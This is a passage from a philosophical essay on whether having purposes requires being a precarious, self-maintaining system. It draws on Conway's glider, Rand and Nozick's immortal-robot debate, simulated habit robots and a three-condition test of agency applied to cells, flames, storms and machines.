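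Of these cases, a candle flame is the most like a cell. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour supplies the heat. At room temperature neither process would continue without the other, so the flame seems to satisfy Di Paolo's definition. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) follows the philosopher Mark Bickhard in distinguishing a flame from a bacterium because a flame cannot change what it does to find better conditions. The flame therefore lacks adaptivity, but it may still be precarious.

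### The glider in the Game of Life

These claims are hard to check in detail on a real cell, which has thousands of interacting processes. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has instead spent two decades studying a pattern called the glider, which *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) treats as a toy model of a minimal autopoietic system.

The glider occurs in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a square grid, where every cell is on or off and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All the cells update at once by two rules:

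- An off cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise stays off.
- An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off.

A glider has five on cells. On an otherwise empty grid it goes through the following cycle, where # is an on cell:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
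. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the start, the top cell has only one neighbour that is on, so it turns off. The off cell just below the middle of the bottom row has three, so it turns on. After four steps the original shape returns, one place down and one place to the right. The glider keeps its form while the grid cells that make it up change, somewhat as a living cell keeps its organisation while exchanging its matter.

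Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, work out the glider's closure. They treat the updating of one cell, given a particular arrangement of its neighbours, as a process comparable to a chemical reaction. They count the layer of off cells around the five on cells as part of the glider, since it forms a boundary. One process enables another when its product is part of the arrangement that triggers the other. Across all the surroundings a glider can survive, this gives a network of 352 processes with 5,912 links between them. Like the bacterium's warming of the water, 32 of these processes are enabled by others but enable none, so they are not part of the closure. They involve cells that the glider sheds as it moves.

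A single extra on cell shows how the surroundings can affect a glider. Suppose the glider is at the start of its cycle and the cell two places above its top cell is turned on. Three of the glider's boundary cells then have two neighbours that are on, rather than one, but an off cell needs three to turn on, so they stay off. The extra cell has no neighbours that are on, so it turns off. After one step, the grid is the same as it would have been without the extra cell.

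If the extra cell goes two places to the right of the bottom row instead, it gives a third "on" neighbour to each of two boundary cells that already had two. Both turn on, which leaves seven on cells instead of five. The next step leaves four, the one after that leaves one, and then the grid is empty.

Beer and his co-authors counted about 144 quadrillion possible arrangements of a 78-cell region with a glider at the centre and its near surroundings around it. The glider lasts to the next step in about 183 trillion of them, or roughly one in 786. It therefore has definite viability limits, which follow from its organisation and the rules of the game. A glider on a sparse grid may have better prospects than this ratio suggests, because the count gives crowded surroundings the same weight as nearly empty ones.

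### Three kinds of fragility

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to illustrate three types of fragility, which they call systemic, processual and thermodynamic. They distinguish these types by which features of the system are built in, or hardwired, and which are emergent. Only emergent features can disintegrate if they are not continually maintained, because the model supplies the hardwired ones whatever happens.

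Drawing on this work, Beer and colleagues explain that a system is systemically precarious only if its identity emerges from some underlying material into which the system can decay. The glider meets this condition. After the fatal disturbance above, the glider was gone, but the grid and its cells remained and followed the same rules.

Many models of cells do not meet this condition. In the simple model from the discussion of adaptivity, a cell had to keep its energy x above 2. The arithmetic works the same way when x falls to 1.9, and the cell "dies" there only because the modeller stipulated it. Beer and colleagues call such limits extrinsic and report that they are by far the most common kind in computational biology. For instance, a modeller may decide that a simulated protocell has died when its internal pressure exceeds some value. Such a limit may describe a real cell accurately, but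 it does not explain why the cell has that limit.

The contrast between hardwired and emergent aspects can also distinguish the glider from a bacterium. The glider as a whole is emergent, but the grid and the update rules are hardwired. The glider's ability to persist without fuel is also hardwired, because the standard Game of Life contains nothing that corresponds to energy. On an empty, endless grid, a glider would go on for ever. In a bacterium, the enzymes that carry out the reactions are themselves products that decay, and replacing them uses fuel. A system can thus be fragile as a whole even though the machinery that keeps it going cannot decay. Saying which aspects of a system would decay without maintenance is therefore more informative than simply calling the system precarious.

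### Is precariousness a matter of degree?

Di Paolo's definition seems to treat each process as either precarious or not. Yet *Extended Life* also treats precariousness as a matter of degree when it follows Jonas in saying that animals gained freedom "at the cost of more precariousness". One of its examples is the water boatman, an insect that breathes underwater from a bubble of air trapped by tiny hairs on its abdomen. The bubble lets the insect stay under longer, but relying on it may be riskier than ordinary breathing.

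"More precarious" here means more exposed to danger, not more dependent on one's own network of processes. The definition concerns dependence, so a safe, well-fed organism is as precarious in Di Paolo's sense as a starving one. A bacterium in rich broth, for example, depends on its network as much as one in a pond that is running out of food, even though only the second is in danger.

Gaul argues that a system can be near its viability limits or far from them only in the sense that it will actually last for a shorter or longer time. On this view, talk of a narrow escape reflects an observer's idea of what might have happened. This seems too strong, because a bacterium with large reserves would survive many possible famines that would kill one with small reserves. The two bacteria differ in this way now, even if no famine comes.

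It can also be unclear where the limit lies. A block in the Game of Life is a square of four on cells, each of which stays on because the other three are on. If an experimenter turns one off, the other three turn it back on at the next step. One could say that the block survived the damage, or that it ceased to exist and a new one formed in its place. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) points out that, on Beer's account, a pattern whose closure breaks has lost its identity even if the closure then recovers. Beer and his co-authors acknowledge that this is a choice. If they counted immediate recovery as survival, the glider's viability limits would change, so they describe those limits as still partly dependent on the observer.

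This is awkward for anyone who wants a norm that holds whether or not anyone is studying the system. But the observer only has to decide whether a brief interruption counts as the end, and the rules of the game determine everything else.

### Timescales and components

Deciding whether an organism's processes are precarious requires specifying a period, because hardly any process in a bacterium would run down within a millisecond if the rest of the cell stopped. The natural choice is the time in which the organism's network of processes normally renews its parts. A rock also wears away over a million years, but it is not precarious, because no network of processes within it was holding off the wear.

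Dormant cells make this choice harder. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, note that some cells survive harsh conditions as spores with almost no metabolism, so it is hard to tell whether they are still viable. A spore's parts can last a long time with little support from one another, so over a few weeks it barely seems precarious. The paper also cites evidence that dormant yeast cells die when they lose the ability to express genes, which suggests that the parts still depend on one another over a longer period. But a timescale based on how long the network normally takes to renew its parts gives little guidance for a cell that has almost stopped renewing them. A defender of the life-based criterion might have to say that a spore has purposes only in a reduced sense until it revives.

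The nervous system raises a related difficulty. *Modeling non-dual awareness via constraint closure* observes that claims of closure usually presuppose an organisation that stays much the same at a given level of detail and timescale. This assumption causes few problems for metabolism, because the same cycles of reactions continue. But groups of neurons continually form and dissolve, at several speeds at once, so it is less clear which network is supposed to be sustaining itself.

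It is also unclear which processes belong on the list. McShaffrey and colleagues ask how finely biologists should divide a cell into processes, and which of these are fundamental. Even gene expression is not a safe candidate, because neutrophils, a type of immune cell, can expel their own DNA as a net to trap microbes and remain active for a while afterwards. More recent work also shows that if enough mitochondria survive, a cell can recover after the outer membranes of its mitochondria, which supply most of its energy, become porous. Biologists used to think that such a cell was committed to dying. McShaffrey and colleagues expect that no selected subset of processes will predict immediate survival in every case.

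The choice of components also matters for the computer. Its chips do not decay when the power goes off, but the electric charges in its main memory leak away in seconds or less, so a controller has to rewrite them many times a second. If the charges count among the computer's processes, then part of the machine does depend on constant renewal. The computer still doesn't meet Di Paolo's definition, because the charges do not rebuild the controller in turn.

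A note in Di Paolo's *Extended Life* says that his definition of adaptivity assumes observers can agree on the appropriate granularity and timescale, and that their agreement reflects the danger to the organism. Such agreement would not make judgments of precariousness arbitrary, because once biologists have chosen a process and a period, whether the process would stop without the rest of the cell is a matter of fact. But a defender who says that the cell's norms are its own also needs a reason, based on the cell, for choosing one scale over another. The best available basis is probably the rate at which the cell replaces its parts.

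### Can a simulated system be precarious?

Di Paolo's argument about Bittorio seems to rule out the glider too. The rules of the Game of Life continue to operate whether or not the grid contains a glider, just as Bittorio's rule continues to operate on a blank ring. Yet Beer and Di Paolo later used the glider as an example of precariousness.

Whether the glider passes Di Paolo's test depends on what counts as a process. If the processes are the update rules, the glider fails, but so does a bacterium, since the laws of chemistry do not depend on any bacterium. Beer and his co-authors define a process as a particular update of a particular cell, which is the equivalent of a chemical reaction. These updates do depend on the glider, since any one of its five on cells would turn off at the next step if it were alone on the grid. Under this definition the glider passes the test, and some of Bittorio's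 patterns might too.

However, this reading may be too generous. The motionless block also passes, because each of its four cells would turn off without the other three, and it is odd to describe a square that never changes as constantly staving off collapse. The comparison with the laws of chemistry also leaves one point in the earlier argument unanswered. A bacterium makes and has to replace the enzymes that let its reactions run at a useful speed, whereas a glider does not maintain the computer that carries out the updates in the Game of Life.

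A more elaborate simulation could reduce this gap. Programmers could include enzymes that decay, fuel that runs out and membranes that leak, so that far more of the simulated cell would be emergent and need maintenance. The lowest-level rules would still be hardwired, but the same is presumably true of physics. Di Paolo would probably still object that a simulated enzyme does not decay in the relevant sense, because he specifies an equivalent *physical* situation and ties precariousness to the impermanence of materials. Someone who accepts this will conclude that no simulation can be precarious, however detailed. But their reason will be that precariousness requires physical decay, not that the lowest-level rules are independent of what the cell does, since that is true of bacteria as well.

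Some researchers already apply the term more freely than Di Paolo does. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* studies growing neural cellular automata, in which a small trained neural network updates every cell of a grid so that the cells grow into a shape and repair it after damage. The finished shape looks still, but its cells keep changing slightly in a recurring pattern. Suppressing these changes made the shape recover less well from damage, and the paper presents this as an empirical analogue of Di Paolo's precariousness. To meet his definition, the changes would have to sustain the processes that produce them as well as help the shape recover, but the trained network that performs the updates stays the same whether or not the shape recovers.

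## Purposes that do not serve survival, and agents that could not die

If staying in existence is the norm that makes an organism's behaviour purposeful, its purposes ought to help it survive. Many do not. A sockeye salmon stops feeding when it leaves the sea, swims upriver on its reserves, spawns, and dies within weeks. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed sting catches in the skin and tears out with part of her abdomen as she pulls away, killing her. During the siege of Leningrad, several botanists starved to death while guarding a seed collection that included rice.

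### What the counterexamples show

None of these cases refutes the life-based criterion as it stands. The criterion limits purposes to systems that produce and maintain themselves, and the salmon, the bee and the botanists were all such systems. A counterexample would have to be something that has purposes without maintaining itself.

The cases do weaken the argument for the criterion. That argument derives an organism's norms from the fact that some states would kill it. This may explain why running out of energy is bad for a salmon at sea, but it does not explain why a salmon that spawns and dies has succeeded while one that turns back and lives another month has failed.

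A defender could reply that the self-maintaining system is the whole line of salmon. But nothing that young salmon do sustains their parents, who die before the eggs hatch. The line therefore lacks the mutual dependence that holds among a cell's processes. Natural selection explains spawning more easily, and some theories of function start from selection, but those theories are rivals to the life-based criterion.

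The same reply works better for the bee. Workers feed the queen and the larvae, the queen lays the eggs, and the larvae grow into new workers, so a hive does maintain itself through parts that depend on one another. A fatal sting can protect this organisation much as the death of an infected cell can protect an animal. The drawback is that the purpose now seems to belong to the hive. The bee has it only as a part, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood.

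The botanists were saving seeds mostly for strangers, and they could have eaten some of them, so the survival of a hive or family line does not explain their choice. They had to stay alive to guard the collection, so survival was a means to their project, and they gave up their lives when the two conflicted. Their case shows that a living being can have a purpose that outranks its own life, but not that something without a life could have had the same purpose.

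### Rand's indestructible robot

We can test whether purposes require vulnerability by considering an invulnerable agent. In *The Objectivist Ethics* (1961), the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand asks us to imagine an immortal robot that moves and acts, but that nothing can affect, change, damage or destroy. She concludes that it would have nothing to gain or lose and so "could have no interests and no goals". In her view, only living things face the alternative of existing or not existing, and things can be good or bad for them only because they face it.

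Rand held that all the functions of an organism, from an amoeba's feeding to the circulation of human blood, have the single goal of keeping it alive, and that plants and animals cannot act for their own destruction. The salmon and the bee are plain counterexamples. She explains in a footnote that when she calls an automatic function "goal-directed" she means only that it results in the preservation of the organism's life, and that she reserves "purposive" for conscious action. By that definition, a sting that kills the bee is not goal-directed.

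Her robot is also a poor test because she takes away too much. If nothing can change it in any respect, it cannot register where it is or whether it has reached anything, so it could not use errors to correct its course. It would therefore have no goal even on the cybernetic account, which doesn't mention life. A fair test would remove only the possibility of destruction and leave the robot able to sense, learn and correct itself.

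Harry Binswanger, a philosopher and longtime associate of Rand, defended the claim more carefully in *The Biological Basis of Teleological Concepts*. He starts from much the same point as Jonas, whom he cites: organisms have needs because they must act to stay in existence. The difficult cases for him are actions that consciousness does not direct, such as the healing of a wound. According to his definition, as quoted on Find Enlightenment, an archive of Objectivist discussions, such an action has a goal if the mechanism behind it exists and works as it does because reaching that goal helped the organism survive on earlier occasions. This fits the heart well but not the bee's sting, because earlier stings helped colonies survive but killed the bees that delivered them.

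In a 1977 letter to the philosopher Robert Nozick, published on the Ayn Rand Society's blog Check Your Premises, Binswanger also imagines an indestructible robot that gathers stones into piles. The robot leaves footprints as well as piles, and he asks what could make the piles its goal and the footprints a mere effect. He distinguishes the heart's pumping from its thumping on the ground that the pumping benefits the animal. Nothing benefits the robot, so he concludes that it has no goal, leaving aside those of its designers.

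But an experimenter could also tell the piles from the footprints by scattering a pile to see if the robot rebuilds it, then sweeping away the footprints to see if it goes back to replace them. If it restores only the piles, it shows the persistence and plasticity that Fulda describes, and the experimenter can establish this without mentioning its survival. Binswanger could still insist that the robot has nothing at stake. That may be true, but having something at stake is then a separate requirement for having a goal, and the difference between piles and footprints doesn't support that requirement.

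In the letter, Binswanger also argues that people have no "spare time" to pursue things unrelated to life, because whatever does not help a person to live takes time and energy away from what does. This is an argument about what people should value. It does not show that the botanists lacked the purpose of saving the seeds, and their conduct is hard to explain without that purpose.

### Nozick's criticism

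Binswanger was answering Nozick's *On the Randian Argument* (1971). *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a hostile commentary from Conjectures and Refutations, outlines Nozick's paper. Nozick asked whether someone could program a machine to value states of affairs that make no difference to it. If so, the machine would have values but nothing to lose. He also asked why Rand's robot could not read her novel *Atlas Shrugged*, be convinced by its arguments and adopt its values. Binswanger replied that one of those arguments would convince the robot that it couldn't have values. More seriously, he said that reading the book might change the robot's movements, but their outcome would still not matter to it.

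These examples do little to settle the dispute, because defenders of the life-based criterion will say that the programmed machine has only derived purposes, and critics will deny that an outcome matters only to something that could die. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Rand, which Check Your Premises quotes, reports the complaint that her argument assumes what it needs to prove, namely that nothing can harm a non-living thing. It adds that real robots can suffer damage through their own failures, and so by her reasoning should have values. This is a bigger problem for Rand than for Di Paolo. A robot that lets its battery run flat has failed at something, but its parts, unlike a cell's enzymes, do not depend on the activity of the whole to continue existing.

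In his other main objection, Nozick grants that only living things have values and asks how it would follow that life itself is a value. One could appeal to the principle that whatever all values depend on is itself valuable. But if Rand is right, all values depend on our being mortal and destructible, so by the same principle these would be valuable too. This is absurd, at least as an account of what organisms pursue. A bacterium swimming towards sugar may need to be fragile to have a purpose, but it is not trying to be fragile. Similarly, precariousness could be a condition of having purposes even if not all purposes serve survival.

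Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, argues that vulnerability is neither sufficient nor necessary for values. He first imagines a robot that must act in certain ways to avoid destruction but feels nothing. Moen thinks its activity would only be "moving stuff around", with no significance for the robot. He then imagines a robot that cannot cease to exist but has the full range of human emotions. This robot would be very sad if its house burned down, so it seems to have a good reason not to burn it down.

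Moen adds two human cases. A patient has reason to pay five dollars for an anaesthetic before an operation, even if it will change nothing but the pain. A condemned prisoner who can choose between a lethal injection, which takes ten minutes, and crucifixion, which takes two days, has reason to choose the injection, even though it means dying sooner. The patient and the prisoner are both living organisms, so these cases show only that some purposes do not aim at survival. The emotional robot is more important because, if such a robot is possible, it would be a counterexample to the criterion itself.

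An Objectivist could deny that Moen's robot is possible by arguing that pleasure and pain exist to guide organisms towards what keeps them alive. Moen accepts that they evolved for this, but says a capacity can exist without serving its original purpose. He thinks values depend on the capacity to feel, which would exclude bacteria as well as most machines. Someone who thinks bacteria have purposes can use his robot against Rand, but cannot accept his explanation of it.

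### Immortal overnight

Suppose a translator becomes unable to die or be injured overnight, but her memories, feelings and abilities stay the same. Some of her purposes, such as taking her blood-pressure pills, no longer have a point. But she is halfway through translating a novel, and she wants her daughter, who is still mortal, to learn to swim. It would be very strange if she had these purposes when she went to bed but only behaved as if she had them the next morning.

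Applied strictly, the life-based criterion implies that this would happen. By Di Paolo's definition, her bodily processes are precarious only if they would run down without one another's support, and now they would not. Stendera (2022), in *Beyond Disintegration*, reports the enactive philosopher Tom Froese's view that precariousness enables a living being to have concerns at all. On this view, an agent that got rid of its precariousness would end its own way of being.

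Stendera distinguishes immortality from what some advocates of life extension call amortality, in which people no longer age but can still die. An amortal translator would still be precarious, as *Hydra* is, so the criterion would allow her purposes to continue. Only the inability to die raises the problem. The Atlas Society's *Immortality and Value* reads Rand as discussing this inability, and says that an immortal being "would not need values". But the translator can have a purpose that she does not need, since she does not need to finish the novel even now, while she is mortal.

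The case separates two claims about what precariousness does:

- **Arising:** purposes come into existence only in precarious systems.
- **Continuing:** a system has purposes only for as long as it is precarious.

The translator's case does not count against the claim about arising, because she acquired all her purposes as a mortal, with a brain that evolved in mortal animals. Moen's remarks about pleasure and pain lend the claim some support. He suggests that if we all suddenly became indestructible, the capacity to feel might gradually disappear, because it would use resources without helping anyone survive. On his account the loss would be gradual, so people already alive would not lose their purposes at once.

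Defenders of the criterion, however, need the claim that an agent must stay precarious to keep its purposes. On their view, the bacterium has a purpose because of how it is organised now, whatever its origin. If an agent could keep its purposes after losing its precariousness, we could not conclude that a system has no purposes just because it isn't precarious today. We would also have to look into its history.

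A defender may answer that intuitions about an impossible person are weak evidence, since it is hard to imagine the translator without tacitly treating her as mortal. This caution is reasonable, but it applies equally to Rand's robot, which is no more possible. The claim about continuing then gets no support from thought experiments of this kind.

### Identities above metabolism

Enactive writers have a better reply, that they never meant bare survival. Jonas wrote in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that survival is an inadequate standard for evaluating life. If lasting were the point, he argued, life should never have begun, because a stone lasts more securely than any organism. Di Paolo similarly writes in a note to *Extended Life* that life without precariousness would be "indifferent permanence" rather than a better sort of life. In Stendera's account of Froese, a living being's most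 fundamental concern is to continue its own individual way of living.

The reply needs an account of what a manner of living is and why someone might die for it. Rand needed one too, and said that the standard for human beings is survival "qua man", meaning the life proper to a rational being. Moen objects that the meaning of this phrase shifts. At first it refers to the fact that people must live as their nature requires if they are to live at all. Later it becomes advice about which of many possible lives is best, and the need to survive cannot support that advice.

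Enactivists try to avoid this problem by saying that people maintain other things besides their bodies. *Extended Life* proposes "embedded and intersecting" forms of self-sustaining identity, of which metabolism is only one. In *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) describe autonomous systems as the result of self-sustaining processes that constitute an identity under precarious circumstances, a description that does not mention metabolism. A habit can last because each performance makes the next more likely. A weekly chess club can last because members come to play one another, and it will dissolve if enough of them stop coming.

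On this view, a person can act for one of these identities at the expense of another. The botanists' institute could not have continued its work if they had eaten the collection, and each had spent years becoming the kind of scientist who would not eat it. The immortal translator could keep some purposes in the same way, because her working habits and friendships could still break down even though her body could not.

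This accounts for lifelong commitments better than for sudden ones. Troynovant's *Life and Value in Ayn Rand's Ethics* discusses Tony, a character in *Atlas Shrugged* who changes sides, is fatally wounded when he tries to warn a steelmaker of a plot against his mill, and uses his last minutes to deliver the warning. He cannot be trying to preserve his life, and because he has only just changed sides, he hardly has an established way of life to preserve. A defender could say that he is maintaining a new identity, but if one can invent an identity to fit any action, the theory no longer explains why he acts.

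### A simulated robot with habits

Testing whether a habit can sustain itself requires knowing in detail how it works. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) built a computer model of habits based on a footpath across a meadow, where walkers wear down the grass and the bare ground attracts more walkers.

In the main experiments, a simulated robot with two wheels and two light sensors moves around a flat arena with a lamp in the middle. Two sensor readings and two motor speeds describe its state at any moment. As the robot moves, its controller stores records called nodes, each of which contains a past state, the direction in which that state was changing, and a weight. When the robot comes close to a recorded state, the node pushes the motors to change as they did before and pulls the robot towards the recorded state. The controller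 averages the effects of all nearby nodes, and heavier nodes count for more.

The weight w of each node follows a simple rule:

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

Here d measures how close the robot's present state is to the one recorded in the node. It equals 1 for an exact match and is almost zero once the two are a tenth of the full range apart. A node that the robot never revisits therefore loses one unit of weight per unit of time, and after 1,000 units it has about 15 per cent of the influence of a new node. A node's weight holds steady only if the robot spends at least a tenth of its time in or near the recorded state.

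In one experiment, a simple training program drove the robot towards the lamp for 100 units of time and then handed control to the nodes. Egbert and Barandiaran repeatedly moved the robot to random places, but it continued to approach the lamp. This behaviour lasted longer than the original nodes could have remained effective without reinforcement, because approaching the lamp renewed the nodes that made the robot approach it.

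In another experiment, the robot had no training and began with 5,000 nodes generated by random walks. It still settled into repeated patterns, which Egbert and Barandiaran sorted by eye into five types. In one type, it circled the lamp along a square path with rounded corners. Not every pattern was stable. One randomly initialised robot kept turning in a tight loop that brought it slightly closer to the lamp each time, until it reached states where other nodes took over.

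The habit that persists here is a circuit running through the nodes, the robot's movements and the lamp. It breaks down when something prevents the behaviour for long enough. If an experimenter held the robot still, the nodes for circling would fade and the habit would disappear, but the robot would be undamaged. The robot has no metabolism or fuel to run out of, and Egbert and Barandiaran note that the model contains no thermodynamics. A habit's limits therefore differ from its host's, and Egbert and Barandiaran acknowledge that a habit can harm its host.

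The habit meets much of the definition of precariousness, because the nodes would lose their influence without the behaviour and the behaviour would not recur without the nodes. It is much less clear whether the habit is adaptive. After a disturbance, the pull towards familiar states often brings the robot back, but nothing in the controller detects that a habit is close to dying out and acts to save it. Egbert and Barandiaran leave the adaptivity of habits to future work. They also leave open whether one habit could be enough for genuine agency or whether agency requires a community of habits that regulate one another.

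### The dilemma

If purposes must serve metabolism, the life-based criterion stays tied to life but cannot explain why the botanists guarded the seeds or why the immortal translator would finish her novel. Many human projects can be explained if a self-sustaining habit can be a source of purposes in its own right, but then having purposes does not require life, because Egbert and Barandiaran's robot has such a habit and nothing in it is alive.

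Some enactive writers seem willing to accept this. Egbert and Barandiaran call habits "sensorimotor life-forms", and quote Di Paolo's earlier suggestion that we could invest robots "not with life, but with the mechanisms for acquiring a way of life". The phrase "organised as living things are" can perhaps cover such habits. But a bacterium makes the enzymes that keep it going, whereas the simulated robot's habit only renews numbers in a controller that somebody else built and that would keep working without the habit. Anyone who accepts the habit as a source of purpose has given up much of what self-production originally meant.

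Smoking is a problem for a defender who tries to keep the connection with life by saying that habits produce purposes only in a living body. The habit sustains itself through the smoker's repeated acts, and it can shorten the smoker's life. If it still gives the smoker a purpose, it doesn't do so by serving metabolism, and the defender has to explain why a metabolism must be present at all. If the purpose counts only when it serves the body, the botanists are again a counterexample. The defender could also require habits to support one another, so that a stray compulsion doesn't count as the person's own purpose. This would deal with a smoker who wants to stop, but a machine could have mutually supporting habits too.

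Requiring physical decay, as Di Paolo's definition does, would not be enough either. It would exclude the simulation, but not a physical robot whose memory traces faded unless its own movements renewed them. Whether any existing trained agent works like this depends on how its memory and behaviour sustain each other, not on whether it is alive.

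## Which systems pass: cells, flames, storms, robots and trained agents

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed a test that makes it easier to decide whether a habit, a storm or a trained agent has purposes of its own. They reviewed definitions of agency from robotics, AI and biology and found that these shared the idea that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in a particular environment. They turned this idea into three conditions and hold that a system is an agent if and only if it meets all of them. Since a system that meets them has goals of its own, their test for agency also works for intrinsic purpose.

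### Three conditions

The first condition is individuality, which means that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by building its own membrane. A desk, lamp and computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every boundary depended on an observer, the observer's own boundary would depend on another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some individuals must define themselves, though not that every agent must.

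The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the agent must be the source of what it does. It need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird acts while the wind carries it. Nor do measures of statistical influence settle the matter, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that the agent can change the conditions under which it and its environment interact:

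dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

In the first two equations, the system's state S and the environment's state E each change in a way that depends on both, given certain background conditions. In the third, which applies only at certain times, the system's state changes one of those conditions, p. The diver's legs change p when they push her off the edge, and gravity then pulls her down. The relation is asymmetrical because the environment typically has no matching control over p.

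The third condition, normativity, requires an agent to regulate its interactions by a norm that comes from the agent itself. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease originates in the person but follows no norm of hers. By contrast, when a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets one of the kitten's own norms, but the mother is the one acting.

Barandiaran and colleagues combine the conditions in a formal definition. An agent is a precarious, operationally closed network of processes that changes its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. They consider life sufficient for agency but not necessary, because the processes could be patterns of nerve activity or social habits as well as chemical reactions.

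The table applies the test to the main examples. It divides normativity into two parts, a limit that nobody assigned and regulation that responds to a limit. Barandiaran and colleagues think asymmetry and normativity make little sense without individuality, so a "yes" under asymmetry for an artefact means only that what people identify as the device changes how it interacts with its surroundings.

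| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming bacterium | Yes | Yes | Limit and regulation | Passes |
| Dormant spore | Weakly | As a capacity | Both, but mostly suspended | Borderline |
| Virus particle | No | No | Neither | Fails |
| Candle flame | Arguably | Doubtful | Limit only | Fails |
| Hurricane | Arguably | Doubtful | Limit only | Fails |
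| Thermostat | No | Yes | Regulation only | Fails |
| Homeostatic robot | No | Yes | Regulation only | Fails |
| Soft robot that senses damage | No | Yes | Regulation and part of a limit | Fails |
| Self-sustaining habit in a robot | Arguably | Yes | Limit; regulation unclear | Borderline |
| Chatbot of 2023 | No | Little | Neither | Fails |
| Trained agent of late 2026 | No | Mostly | Regulation only | Fails |

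### Bacteria, spores and viruses

The bacterium is the standard example of a system that passes, but *E. coli* passes less neatly. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. *E. coli*, however, steers mainly by receptors that detect sugar, whether or not the cell can use it. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that mutants unable to metabolise the sugar galactose still swam towards it.

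*Defining Agency* says in a note that a subsystem which regulates by a fixed norm, whatever state the agent is in, acts as an external constraint on the agent. Taken strictly, the note could disqualify much of *E. coli*'s swimming. The formal definition is more lenient. It requires only that the behaviour help to maintain the cell, and swimming towards sugar usually does. The lenient reading seems better, because the cell builds its own receptors and motors and could not keep them without its metabolism. But on that reading, a fixed goal is not by itself a reason to exclude a machine.

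A dormant spore has almost stopped maintaining itself, so it meets the first condition only weakly. It meets the second more easily, because Barandiaran and colleagues require only that a system be able to change its interactions at certain times. Spores of *Bacillus subtilis* keep some of this capacity while dormant. Each brief exposure to nutrients makes them release a little stored potassium, which brings them closer to waking. But they are using up a reserve that the parent cell left them, and they resume self-production only after they wake.

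A virus particle has no such capacity. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, contrasts bacteria, which process energy, with viruses, which are inert outside a cell. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, likewise argue that a virus lacks the organisation to produce functional behaviour by itself, even though it replicates inside a host.

Dependence on a host cannot be the whole reason viruses fail the criteria. Some parasitic bacteria also live only inside other cells and take many of their nutrients from them, but they still build their own membranes and proteins, whereas a virus relies on its host for that work. One could count the infected cell as the virus's active stage, and it does regulate itself for a while, but then the system that meets the criteria is a cell.

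### Flames and hurricanes

A candle flame comes closer to passing than a virus does. It arguably meets the first condition because its heat and its fuel supply depend on each other. It also helps to sustain itself by acting on its surroundings, since the hot air rising from it draws in fresh air from below. The formal definition counts a change in the interaction as adaptive if it helps to maintain the system, so a literal reading may admit the flame.

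Excluding the flame requires the stronger idea of adaptivity from *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005). An adaptive system has to detect danger and counteract it. A flame that runs short of oxygen makes the shortage worse, because the upward flow of hot air weakens and draws in even less oxygen.

A hurricane poses the same problem on a larger scale. Water evaporates from a warm sea, rises and condenses. This releases heat, which lowers the pressure at the storm's centre, so air flows in faster and evaporates more water. The wind and the evaporation sustain each other, so the hurricane is plausibly a precarious individual. But it goes mostly where larger winds carry it, and it weakens if they carry it over land or cold water. A slow hurricane can also weaken itself by stirring up cold water from below. Hurricanes have no mechanism that detects the loss of heat and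 steers them back towards warmer water.

Strong hurricanes can appear to repair themselves. A second ring of thunderstorms forms outside the eyewall, the ring around the storm's eye, and cuts off the eyewall's supply of moist air. The old eyewall breaks down and the storm weakens, but it may then strengthen again around the new ring. The new ring causes the weakening, however, so the process is not a response to danger.

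Di Paolo introduced adaptivity to explain how a system's condition can be better or worse short of death, so it is not just an ad hoc requirement for excluding flames and storms. Researchers can also test for it without first deciding whether the system is alive. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity needs a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the processes it regulates. In *E. coli*, for example, a mutation can disable the control of tumbling but leave metabolism intact, so the mutant still grows in broth but no longer drifts towards sugar. A candle flame has no separate control that an experimenter could disable without changing how the wax burns.

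The same test also applies to systems its proposers did not have in mind, such as the oil droplets chemists have made that swim along a gradient of acidity, powered by a reaction at their own surface. A droplet looks much more like a bacterium than a flame does, but the same surface effects both propel and steer it, so it too seems to lack a decoupled regulator.

Other writers exclude flames for different reasons. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that flames and vortices do not produce and repair the constraints that sustain them. This fits a candle flame, which burns on a wick supplied by the candle's maker, better than a hurricane, which builds the eyewall that channels its air. Soto and Sonnenschein point out that flames arise spontaneously, whereas every organism comes from an earlier organism. Descent from an earlier organism would be too strict a requirement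 for purpose, because it would exclude the first cell and the bacterium that chemists assemble from bottled ingredients.

### Robots that regulate themselves

Unlike a flame, a thermostat has a separate regulating part, a switch that responds to the temperature and can fail while the boiler still works. But the thermostat's parts do not sustain one another, and the householder chooses its limit. A machine looks more like an organism when the variable it regulates is inside the machine itself.

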